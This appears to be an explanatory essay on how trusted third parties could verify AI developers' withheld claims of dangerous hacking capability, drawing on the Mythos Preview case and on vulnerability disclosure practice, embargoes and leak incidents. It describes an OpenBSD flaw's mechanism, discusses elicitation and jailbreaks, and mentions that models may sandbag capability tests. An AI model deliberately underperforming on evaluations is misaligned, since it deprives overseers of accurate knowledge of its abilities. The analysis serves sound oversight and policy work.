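# Trusted intermediaries for verifying dangerous AI capabilities that developers keep secret

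## What would a third party be asked to confirm?

A withheld capability claim is an AI developer's statement about what its model can do, made without publishing the evidence needed to check it. Developers usually say they withhold the evidence because it would help attackers. Software security has faced a similar problem for decades, and people in that field often use an intermediary, a third party that receives the secret in order to check it, pass it on or announce it. The question of whether an intermediary could do the same for AI models became much more practical on 7 April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public.

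### The Mythos Preview announcement

Anthropic's main claims were about hacking. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use. An exploit is an attack that uses the flaw, typically a short program or a crafted message that crashes a machine or takes control of it. A patch is the software maker's fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't had time to fix. Once a patch is public, the flaw is called an "N-day", and it remains dangerous on every machine without the patch.

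*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. It wrote 181 working exploits for a set of already patched flaws in Firefox, while Anthropic's previous best model wrote two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to write an exploit overnight and had a complete one in the morning.

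The researchers described a few of the flaws in full. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When a computer acknowledges data from another, it can name the range of bytes it has received. OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was plausible, but not the start. An attacker could place the start about 2^31 bytes away, where the system's 32-bit arithmetic overflows. The machine would then treat one number as both too low and too high, delete the only entry in a list, try to write to the place where the entry had been, and crash. Even an explanation this short gives an attacker a good part of what they need, but it is harmless now because OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed the flaw.

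Over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept their details secret. For some of them, it published cryptographic fingerprints of the hidden documents. Anthropic can later use these fingerprints to show that it had the documents when it published them, without the fingerprints themselves revealing what the documents contain.

The model itself went only to a short list of organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year and wanted to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model states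 explicitly that the company's safety policy did not require the restriction. In October 2026 Anthropic loosened the arrangement by opening three tiers of access to security professionals who apply and qualify. The models on offer include a newer one, Mythos 5.1.

Suppose an outside expert had doubted in April that Mythos Preview could break into a fully updated browser. Anthropic could have quickly proved it by publishing one of the model's exploits, but attackers could then have used that exploit against anyone using the browser until it was patched. Anthropic published none, so the expert would have had to rely on the company's word.

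The security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that the public had seen only "a highlight reel", and they wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic had reported that its contractors reviewed 198 of the model's bug reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. That figure does not measure the error rate of the model's unfiltered output.

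The complaint is stronger for some flaws than for others. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are errors in how a program handles memory, which a standard tool detects automatically, so few false reports get through. They concede that they lack this near-perfect check for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in a user with no password. They also extrapolated from the 198 to estimate that the unreviewed findings include over a thousand critical vulnerabilities. An outsider cannot tell how much of the total is supported by each kind of evidence.

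*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, suggests that the developer leave sensitive details out of its public report, give them to an independent third party, and publish that party's statement alongside its own. The value of such a statement depends heavily on how precisely the developer has worded the claim.

### The parts of a capability claim

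A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can carry out or help with seriously harmful tasks, such as breaking into networks. Elicitation means getting the model to show the most it can do in a test. Testers do this by writing better prompts, giving the model tools, letting it run longer, or building a scaffold, which is software that passes the model its instructions, runs the model's commands and feeds back the results.

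The same model can look weak or strong depending on how testers elicit its capabilities. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is really a claim about a testing configuration. Its audit of academic papers found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on "reasoning" models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether that mode was on. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) advises policymakers to ask what the developer claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

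To confirm a claim about hacking, an intermediary would have to establish at least what the task was, how often the model succeeded, what it cost, how much humans helped, and what safeguards were in place. The Mythos Preview documents cover all of these fairly well, and they show how much each can change the meaning of a headline claim.

The 181 Firefox exploits, for example, worked against a test program that imitated one part of the browser. The program lacked the sandbox that normally confines a hijacked web page and Firefox's other layers of defence. Carlini and colleagues explain this in a footnote. If an intermediary confirmed "181 Firefox exploits" without the footnote, many readers would believe there were 181 ways to take over a Firefox user's computer.

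A third party should be asked to confirm the success rate and the cost together. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The full search of a thousand runs cost under $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. The larger figure is the better guide to what an attacker would have to spend, but a developer could truthfully quote either one in a press release.

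Human help varied from case to case. For a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, the researchers gave Mythos Preview only an initial request, and it found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gives an outsider complete control of the server. An independent firm had already got the older Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, with a person guiding it. For some of the browser attacks, Anthropic's staff worked alongside Mythos Preview to make a first exploit more severe. "The model wrote an exploit" would fairly summarize all three cases, but the difference in human help would matter a great deal to an attacker without expertise.

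Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers also keep "helpful only" versions without them. A developer that tests only with safeguards on will understate how dangerous its model would be if someone found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues therefore think developers should ideally test with and without safeguards, and they require a report to state which safeguards were active.

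### Artefacts, abilities and inabilities

A developer's claim to hold a particular artefact is the easiest kind to check. For example, Anthropic said it had an exploit chain that let an attacker write directly to the core of a victim's operating system as soon as the victim opened a web page. An intermediary could take the file, open the page on an ordinary updated machine and see what happened. It would not need access to the model, but it would not learn who or what wrote the exploit, or how many failed attempts came before it.

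To confirm the claim "our model can do this", an intermediary needs access to the model, or at least needs to watch someone run it. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities and asked it to pick out those that looked exploitable. It chose 40, and more than half of its attempts to write a working exploit for them succeeded without further human help. To confirm a result like this, an intermediary would repeat the runs, preferably on unpublished flaws, because in a few cases the model had referred to published walkthroughs of the flaw, and recalling an answer is weaker evidence of ability than working it out. A modest number of successes that didn't rely on recall would be enough to establish the ability, though measuring the exact success rate would take more runs.

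The claim "our model cannot do this" is much harder to confirm. In the Mythos Preview system card, for example, Anthropic concludes that the model does not cross the company's threshold for automated AI research, which it defines as compressing two years of progress into one. It holds this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Capabilities had improved faster than the earlier trend, and Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI speeding up its research. An intermediary could not confirm that explanation by testing the model alone, and would have to study how Anthropic's own research had gone.

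Even where a test exists, inability is harder to confirm than ability, because one working method of elicitation proves that a system has an ability, but the system lacks it only if every method fails, including those that nobody has tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw that researchers discovered only after the system's release. The paper also concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

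A failed test may simply mean that the tester stopped too soon. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, measured this on two simulated networks, one requiring a 32-step attack and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models at different budgets of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau in sight, and the operator needed no particular skill to get the improvement. In its wider work on cyber tests, AISI found that success rises by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget. Over the range tested that is approximately

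p ≈ a + b · log₂(B)

where p is the success rate, B is the token budget, and a and b depend on the model and the tasks. A tester who stops at some B and reports failure has said little about what happens at 10B, and an attacker may be willing to pay for 10B.

Small shortfalls in elicitation can also compound. Gringras and Salahshoor roughly estimate that if a test falls short on nine aspects of its set-up, and each shortfall leaves 90% of the model's capability measurable, the test captures 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the full capability. They admit that the nine factors would not be independent, so the figure is only an illustration.

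AISI encountered this problem with Mythos Preview, which failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at such attacks, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the exercise. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that inability arguments also assume the model is performing the task as well as it can. A model might instead underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

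An intermediary asked to confirm that a model cannot do something should probably refuse that wording. It could instead confirm that a specific version of the model failed specific tasks, and state which tools and budget were available, who did the testing, and how much effort they put in.

### Reasons to withhold, inflate and play down

Developers most readily cite danger as their reason for withholding details, and for unpatched flaws it is a good reason. The Singapore Consensus notes that methods for drawing more dangerous behaviour out of a model could also be sensitive to share. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that this is sometimes necessary, but warns that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study the systems. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should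 Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, add privacy and legal risk. The legal risk may well be larger than their brief mention suggests, because a plaintiff could use a detailed record of what a model can break in court after an attack. When a report omits something, outside readers cannot tell which of these reasons explains the omission.

Secrecy also makes it easy to exaggerate. In Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, the cybersecurity professor Peter Swire said, "The Anthropic announcement was very dramatic and was a PR success, if nothing else." Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said in the same article that organisations rarely lose money by predicting disaster. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that Anthropic had published no false-positive rates and no comparison with existing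 security tools. She also said that withholding the model served the company's "safety first" image while preventing experts from validating its claims.

Anthropic also stood to earn money from Glasswing. Once its $100 million of free credits ran out, participants were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. In the announcement, Anthropic also argued that capabilities like these were one more reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". These interests don't make its claims false. The writer Cal Newport would almost entirely discount what AI companies say until someone independent has verified it. That seems too strong in this case, because Anthropic had named specific flaws that the software's maintainers had already patched.

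A developer can have the opposite motive when a finding of danger would bring delay, new safeguards or regulation. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. An AI developer could mislead readers without going that far, by testing with a small budget and a mediocre scaffold, reporting the low score accurately, and letting readers take it for the model's limit. Vishwarupe and colleagues find that outsiders are least often able to rerun the tests behind reassuring claims, and that a typical statement of low overall risk comes with almost no traceable method.

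A company can have reasons to overstate one capability and understate another at the same time. Anthropic had commercial reasons to make Mythos Preview's hacking sound impressive and regulatory reasons to make its contribution to AI research sound modest. An intermediary therefore could not correct for bias by assuming that every capability is weaker than the company claims.

### Who needs the answer

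Defenders need confirmation soonest, because a bank or a software maintainer has to decide whether to patch within days instead of weeks, and whom to pull off other work to do it. Those decisions depend more on whether attackers will soon have something like Mythos Preview, and what it would cost them to run, than on whether the model is a historic advance.

Governments acted before anyone had settled the question. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of major Wall Street banks on the day of the announcement to discuss the risk. In London, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury began urgent talks with the National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic had briefed US officials beforehand, including some at the Center for AI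 Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, but no law required it to notify anyone.

Rival developers have a more awkward interest. Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model, also for a small set of companies. A rival that believes a claim may copy the restriction or hurry to catch up. Digital Watch notes that under the version of Anthropic's safety policy in force that April, the company no longer promised to withhold an unsafe model if another laboratory had released a comparable one first. A false claim by one developer could therefore make another less cautious. Developers would also be least willing to show their evidence to rivals.

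The public needs the least detail but is also the least able to get it. Schneier and Lie point out that Anthropic was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, and that when it missed a flaw in hospital or power grid software, the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

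## How do security intermediaries handle a flaw that is still secret?

Security researchers have argued for decades about who should be told of a dangerous flaw, and when. At one extreme, the finder tells only the software's maker and both keep it secret, sometimes under a legal agreement. At the other, called full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, including code that demonstrates the attack, and gives the maker less than a day's warning or none.

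In the 1990s, supporters of full disclosure gathered around public mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that the public had a right to know about flaws, and that makers neglected problems they could keep quiet. Google's experience partly supports the complaint about neglect. For over a decade, its researchers reported flaws privately and let makers choose when to publish. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that now hunts for flaws in widely used software, reports that many flaws took more than six months to fix and some were never fixed. But publishing a flaw immediately lets attackers start working on an exploit the same day the maker can start working on a fix.

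The oldest of these intermediaries is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has handled secret flaws since its founding in 1988, according to its *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. It favours a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately so that the product's maker can fix it before anyone publishes the details. The parties agree not to publish before a set date, an arrangement called an embargo. CERT/CC reasons that users deserve to know about flaws in their products, but that publishing before anyone has reviewed the problem exposes them to attack. If the finder and the maker can't agree on a date, the finder may still publish everything, which gives the maker a reason to negotiate.

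### Six kinds of intermediary

Many finders deal with the maker directly. Others can't find anyone at the company who will answer, or know that it has threatened researchers with lawsuits. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can take over the case and pass on the report without revealing the finder's name. Several other kinds of organisation hold information about secret flaws for a while, and they differ widely in how much they learn and how closely they check it.

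| Intermediary | What it receives | What it checks | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator (CERT/CC) | The finder's full report | Whether the report is correct and worth its limited time | The report to affected makers, then usually a public advisory |
| Registry (CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) | A brief description | Whether the flaw needs a number of its own | A public number and a short record |
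| Buyer of flaws (Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro) | Full details, in return for payment | Whether the flaw is real and new | The details to the maker, and early protection to Trend Micro's customers |
| Bounty platform (HackerOne) | Reports meant for its client companies | Whether a report is valid, if the client pays for that service | Reports to the client, and the client's reward to the finder |
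| Closed mailing list (linux-distros) | Unpublished flaws in open-source software, ideally with a fix | Whether the flaw is still secret, and whether the finder has set a date | Encrypted copies to organisations that distribute operating systems |
| Early-warning programme (Microsoft's MAPP) | Details of flaws that Microsoft is about to patch | Which security firms may join | The details to those firms, so that they can prepare to detect attacks |

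MAPP is an intermediary only in a loose sense, since Microsoft runs it and also makes the software. The CVE registry needs the least information, because its main job is to make sure that everyone who cites a number means the same flaw. In *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, the security project Openwall, which hosts linux-distros, advises finders who request a CVE number before publication to reveal only what the registry needs to assign one.

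One flaw can pass through several of these organisations. On 1 July 2026 the X.Org project, whose software draws the windows on many Linux desktops, sent linux-distros advance notice of two flaws. Both already had CVE numbers and tracking numbers from the Zero Day Initiative. The project had set publication for 01:00 on 8 July, and the details went out 55 minutes later.

None of these checks guarantees that a secret report is true. In Openwall's record of linux-distros for January to October 2026, the report that stayed private longest, at almost 58 days, was about shim and GRUB2, two programs that help a computer start up. Its sender had originally wanted 90 days of secrecy, and the subject line of the eventual public posting labeled it "AI slop".

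### One flaw under embargo

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a small software library that opens image files. Makers of phones, browsers and printers have built the library into their products. The library's maker doesn't answer emails, so the researcher sends a report to CERT/CC. By doing so, the researcher agrees that CERT/CC has the final say over how it coordinates the case and what it publishes on its own site. The researcher still owns the information and may publish it elsewhere at any time.

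Analysts at CERT/CC then try to verify the report. The most convincing check would be to reproduce the flaw by opening the researcher's malicious image in a current version of the library and watching it crash. CERT/CC turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or it lacks the staff. If it accepts this one, it tries to contact the library's maker and plans to publish about 45 days after its first attempt, so the maker can't delay publication by not replying.

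The intermediary must also decide whom else to tell. The phone, browser and printer makers all need the fix, and it would be unfair to warn some and surprise the rest. But in *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, CERT/CC advises considering a shorter embargo when many parties are involved, because each new one makes the embargo more likely to fail. CERT/CC lists three ways to deal with a maker whose policy is to publish quickly: shorten the embargo for everyone, tell that maker late, or leave it out until publication. It considers the last option nearly always the worst.

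When a flaw affects many makers at once, even reaching them all is hard work. Researchers writing on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper described one such case. One maker wanted a web form, another used an outside bounty platform, others preferred email, and the maintainers of Unix-like systems had their own encrypted mailing list.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, wrote its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) for flaws that involve several parties. Earlier guidance had mostly assumed one finder and one maker. Security Magazine lists the main principles, which include building relationships and procedures in advance, limiting each party's exposure, using a coordinator where one would help, and responding quickly if the details come out early. The standards bodies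 ISO/IEC (2022) later divided the handling of such flaws into stages, from preparation through verification and release to the work that follows a release. Neither FIRST nor ISO can force a company to respond, so these documents are more useful as checklists than as rules.

In the example, the library's maker finally replies and writes a patch, which CERT/CC helps test. The other makers get the patch privately so they can prepare their own updates. The flaw receives a CVE number. A week or two before the publication date, CERT/CC shows a draft of its advisory to the researcher and the maker. On that date, they all publish, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds an entry.

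A maker that is working in good faith but needs more time can usually get an extension. If it never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn the other makers, sends a last reminder and then publishes.

CERT/CC considers an embargo over once attackers start using the flaw or somebody else publishes it, and advises releasing whatever guidance exists, even without a patch. In May 2026, for instance, a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag reached linux-distros with a planned embargo of five days, and it was public about four hours later. If someone else independently reports the same flaw, it is easier to find than the parties had thought, so they should consider disclosing it sooner.

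### How long the secret lasts

Project Zero set a stricter deadline than ordinary coordinated disclosure because makers had been so slow to fix flaws without one. It gave them 90 days, and a maker that had nearly finished its fix could get 14 more. From 2021, it waited another 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that users had time to install the update.

Most makers met these terms. By July 2025, Project Zero had counted 1,927 flaws reported since it introduced extensions in 2015. Makers fixed 1,629 of them (84.5%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, bringing the total fixed under deadline to 96.9%. Project Zero published the remaining 60 with no patch available to users. It also observed one maker respond 40% faster over seven years, but there was no comparison group, so some of that improvement may have come from makers taking security more seriously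 in general.

The team defended publishing unfixed flaws by arguing that its reports gave attackers little help. A typical report covered only one of the several flaws an attack required, and anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the attack could probably have found a flaw of their own. This argument was reasonable when experts needed weeks to write an exploit, but it is much weaker now that a model such as Mythos Preview can write one overnight.

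Project Zero has now changed the policy, for closely related reasons. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it. The wait will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The team has dropped the 30 extra days and the 14-day extension. She argues that attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so hiding the details after a patch gives users a false sense of safety. Her team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate over each one.

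Until the shorter limits take effect, the new policy is tougher on slow makers but keeps flaws secret for longer when makers fix them quickly. If a maker fixed a flaw on day 20, Project Zero would normally have published it on day 50 under the old rules. Now it waits until day 90 unless the maker asks for earlier publication. A flaw fixed on day 85 used to stay secret until day 115, but Project Zero now publishes it on day 90 too.

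Silvanovich explains that makers had persuaded Project Zero not to jump straight to a 30-day deadline. Some warned that they would rush to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones reported by others. A maker with no hope of meeting the deadline might also have stopped trying.

Three days later, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will cut its own disclosure limit from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It no longer believes the two assumptions behind the old limit: that people write fixes at human speed, and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

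Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether to delay publishing full technical details once a patch is out. Anthropic will withhold them for 30 days, a kind of delay that Silvanovich calls no longer meaningful. Her argument is strong for attackers who have a capable model and the patience to study patches. The delay may still slow less capable attackers, but it also leaves defenders without details they could use to judge how urgent the update is.

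The linux-distros list allows at most 14 days of secrecy and prefers fewer than seven. CERT/CC allows 45 days and Project Zero 90, but both start counting before anyone has written a fix. Openwall, which runs the list, encourages finders to go to the software's own developers first and have a fix ready when they write to the list, and it requires this for the Linux kernel. List members then only have to build the fix into their own systems and test it.

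In 2012 the list's administrator proposed making about a week the normal maximum embargo. Marc replied in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* that members would miss the deadline and put users at risk. The limit is still 14 days, and members mostly finish well within it. Half of the 139 reports the list handled in the first ten months of 2026 were public within 6.73 days.

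Keeping a flaw secret for a long time doesn't guarantee that a fix will be ready when the flaw is announced. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined flaws in Maven, a large collection of shared Java software. A fixed version was available at the official announcement in 81.6% of cases where developers had fixed the flaw quietly, and in 82.8% of cases where they had already made its nature obvious in public. Where no fixed version was available, projects that relied on the software waited weeks to months. The comparison gives no sign that fixes are more often ready when developers keep quiet, but it doesn't show that secrecy is useless, because developers may choose secrecy for more difficult or more dangerous flaws.

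### Announcing a flaw before explaining it

In nearly all of these arrangements, the public hears nothing until the embargo ends. In July 2025, Project Zero began experimenting with disclosing some information earlier. Willis (2025), writing for the team, promised that within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero would publish the maker's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It would not release technical details that could help someone find the flaw.

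The trial was aimed mainly at companies that build products from other companies' parts. A chip maker may finish a fix months before the phone makers that use its chips include it in an update, and the phone makers may not know to ask for it. An early announcement gives them a reason to ask. Willis conceded that it could also bring unwelcome attention to a maker that had no such customers and could only work on its own fix.

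Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the public table of these announcements, listed 44 flaws still within their deadline on 3 November 2026, 33 of them in Apple's software. Another six were past their deadline. Five of those were in Android or Pixel products, so the table also shows missed deadlines by Google, the team's own employer.

Project Zero maintains that an attacker learns almost nothing from the mere existence of a flaw, because all complicated software has flaws. That is persuasive for a single entry, but an attacker can learn more from the table as a whole. For example, it shows that the team reported 14 flaws in Apple's image-decoding software on 25 August 2026 alone, which could help an attacker decide where to point an AI model.

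The trial is the closest thing in this field to a withheld capability claim, since Project Zero asks the public to believe in a flaw that people can't yet inspect. Unlike such a claim, each entry gives a date when the full report is due to become public. If the team had invented a flaw, the maker would know immediately, and everyone else could find out when the report came out.

### Good and bad orders of events

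How would anyone tell whether a coordinator was doing this well? Counting published advisories wouldn't help much, because a flaw can end in an advisory after months of attacks. Householder and Spring (2022), in *Are We Skillful or Just Lucky?*, proposed judging each case by the order in which six events happen:

- V: the maker, or vendor, learns of the flaw.
- F: a fix is ready.
- D: users have the fix installed (deployed).
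- P: the public learns of the flaw.
- X: an exploit becomes public.
- A: attackers use the flaw.

Six events can occur in 6! = 720 orders. A maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and users can't install a fix that doesn't exist, so V must come before F and F before D, which leaves 120 orders. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* reduces these to 70 with two simplifying assumptions. If the public learns of a flaw before the maker does, the maker learns of it immediately afterwards. If an exploit appears before the public knows of the flaw, the public learns of it immediately afterwards.

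CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* compares the possible orders of events using twelve preferences. Nine are that the maker should know about the flaw, the fix should be ready and users should have installed it before each of three events: the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. Two more are that the public should know about the flaw before an exploit becomes public and before attacks begin. The last is that an exploit should become public before attackers use the flaw, because CERT/CC reasons that attackers have a bigger advantage when nobody else has seen the exploit they are using. This preference doesn't mean that anyone ought to publish exploits.

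The best possible order is V, F, D, P, X, A, which satisfies all twelve preferences. The worst is A, X, P, V, F, D, which satisfies none, with attacks coming first and the maker among the last to hear about the flaw.

The model is meant to allow for good outcomes that happen by luck. Suppose that at every step, each event that could come next is equally likely. The worst order starts with an attack, which has a 1/4 chance because four events can come first (V, P, X or A). An exploit then has a 1/3 chance of coming next, and the rest of the order is fixed after that. The worst order therefore has a probability of 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The best order requires luck at five steps and has a probability of 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/384, so chance alone would produce the worst order 32 times as often as the best.

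CERT/CC's *Reasoning over Possible Histories* uses the same assumption to work out how often each preference would hold by chance. The maker would hear of a flaw before attackers used it 75% of the time, so a coordinator that achieved 75% would have shown no skill at all. Users would have the fix before the public knew of the flaw only 3.7% of the time. The model scores an order h by adding up the preferences it satisfies and giving the unlikely ones more weight:

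skill(h) = −Σ log(f_d)

where f_d is how often preference d would hold by chance, and the sum covers the preferences that h satisfies. Getting the fix installed before the public hears counts more than eleven times as much as telling the maker before an attack.

The equal chances are a convenient assumption that nobody has shown to be true, and a different baseline would change the scores. The perfect order is also impossible for most software, because users have to install the update themselves and won't do so until they hear it exists. The best realistic order is V, F, P, D, X, A, which satisfies eleven of the twelve. A company that runs its software on its own servers can do better, because it can install the fix before disclosing the flaw.

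The more serious limitation is that the model records the order of events but not the time between them. CERT/CC acknowledges this and had in mind gaps of minutes to weeks. A case in which users install a fix an hour before attacks start scores the same as one in which they install it a month before. When attackers can turn a patch into an exploit almost immediately, P, X and A may all happen on the afternoon the maker releases the fix, and the length of the gaps matters more to users than the order.

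### What holds an embargo together

Most embargoes are not legally binding. CERT/CC describes an embargo as a courtesy to the maker unless the parties have signed a binding agreement, and getting dozens of companies to sign one is often impractical. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with affected third parties, partly because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks. Participants in embargoes still keep most secrets for the agreed time, even though any of them could sometimes gain by disclosing the flaw early. Art Manion of CERT/CC told CyberScoop for *This one matters, too* that the best result for everyone "may not always be best for each one individually", and that some game theory was involved.

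The parties deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a strong reason to cooperate. A Linux distributor that published a flaw early might get a day of good publicity, but it would risk losing advance notice of every later flaw. On the linux-distros mailing list, that would have meant missing up to 139 warnings in ten months. Makers have a similar reason to treat the researchers who find flaws decently, because a researcher treated badly can simply publish the next flaw.

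People suspected of leaking can be excluded without a formal process. CERT/CC advises against punishing them, but notes that everyone can still choose whom to work with next time. On linux-distros, someone already trusted has to vouch for a new representative, and each new application is discussed in public, so a distributor has a reputation to lose before it receives any secrets.

These pressures work poorly on someone who doesn't expect to deal with the intermediary again. A student who finds one flaw and plans a different career has little to fear from exclusion, and the same is true of a small company that has never heard of CERT/CC. The deadline still works on the company because it doesn't depend on goodwill or future dealings. If the company does nothing, CERT/CC can publish the flaw on day 45 without the company's consent, and the company's customers will want to know why there is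 no patch.

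## Why do embargoed secrets leak?

Most embargoes hold. When one fails, a recipient may have passed the secret on, an outsider may have broken into the channel that carried it, or an employee of the intermediary may have stolen it. Sometimes nobody leaks anything, but outsiders see people preparing a fix and work out the flaw for themselves. The cause is often hard to identify afterwards, and a precaution against one cause may not protect against another.

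### Recipients who pass the secret on

On 15 and 16 March 2003, someone using the name Hack4life posted three unpublished CERT/CC advisories to a public mailing list. Fisher (2003) reports in *CERT, Feds Consider New Reporting Process* that CERT/CC recognised the text as taken directly from messages it had sent to software makers. About 50 makers had access to all three advisories. The official advisory and patch for one of the flaws came out on 17 March, two days after the leak, and the advisory for another on 19 March, three days after.

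In June Hack4life posted another CERT/CC document, about a flaw in programs that open PDF files. Fisher (2003) reported in *CERT Seeks Source of Adobe PDF Flaw Leak* that CERT/CC still didn't know which maker was the source. The source may not have been a maker, since Hack4life had claimed to have stolen the March advisories from CERT/CC's own computers, according to eWeek's *More CERT Documents Leaked*. CERT/CC believed instead that someone with legitimate access had leaked them.

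Hack4life at least published the documents, so everyone knew they had leaked. A recipient who quietly passes a flaw to attackers gives defenders no warning. Microsoft has worried about this with MAPP, its programme for telling security firms about flaws before it patches them. The Wire China reports that MAPP has around 100 partners, most of which get 24 hours' notice, while a smaller group gets up to two weeks. In 2012 Microsoft expelled one partner, the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for disclosing information about a major Windows flaw.

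Later cases are less clear. In 2021 Microsoft examined two more Chinese partners after a group called Hafnium and others attacked its Exchange email servers. Windows Central (2025) states as fact that leaks from MAPP caused those attacks, but The Wire China reports only a suspicion and doesn't name the firms.

### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

The suspicion returned in 2025 with SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. A researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking competition in Berlin in May, and Microsoft scheduled a patch for 8 July. MAPP members received notices about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, cited in BornCity (2025). Microsoft dates the first attempts to exploit the flaws to 7 July, a day before the patch.

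The patch was incomplete. Security researchers first saw large-scale attacks on 18 July, and Microsoft issued an emergency update two days later, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported. The attackers also tried to steal cryptographic keys that could let them back in after a server's owner installed the update.

Paganini (2025), in *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, reports that the SharePoint attacks hit over 400 servers. The victims included the Department of Homeland Security and the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons. Officials told ProPublica that they had no evidence that data was taken from Homeland Security and knew of no sensitive or classified information compromised at the nuclear weapons agency.

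Childs concluded that "a leak happened here somewhere", because the attackers had an exploit before the patch came out and it still worked afterwards. Microsoft investigated whether MAPP was the source, then stopped sending proof-of-concept code (a working demonstration of an attack) to partners in countries where firms must report flaws to the government, including China. Those partners now get a general written description instead, which Windows Central says they receive only when the patch is released. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said China opposes hacking and objected to "smears".

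None of these accounts identifies a firm that leaked, and the evidence fits other explanations too. The competition had shown that someone could break into SharePoint, and attackers then had about seven weeks to look for a way in themselves. Their exploit could have still worked after the patch because Microsoft had made the fix too narrow. ProPublica also found that engineers in China had maintained SharePoint for years, though it is unclear whether they had any role in the attacks.

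The dates are weaker evidence of a leak than they first appear. With three notices in the two weeks before the patch, almost any attack in that period would have come soon after one of them. The large wave of attacks from 18 July could have happened without a leak. By then the faulty patch had been public for ten days, and the security company Code White had announced that it could reproduce the attack, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Patches SharePoint Flaws as Hackers Rush to Exploit Them* (2025). A MAPP leak remains a plausible explanation for the attempts on 7 July, and Microsoft had reason to act on that possibility without proof.

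### Break-ins and insiders

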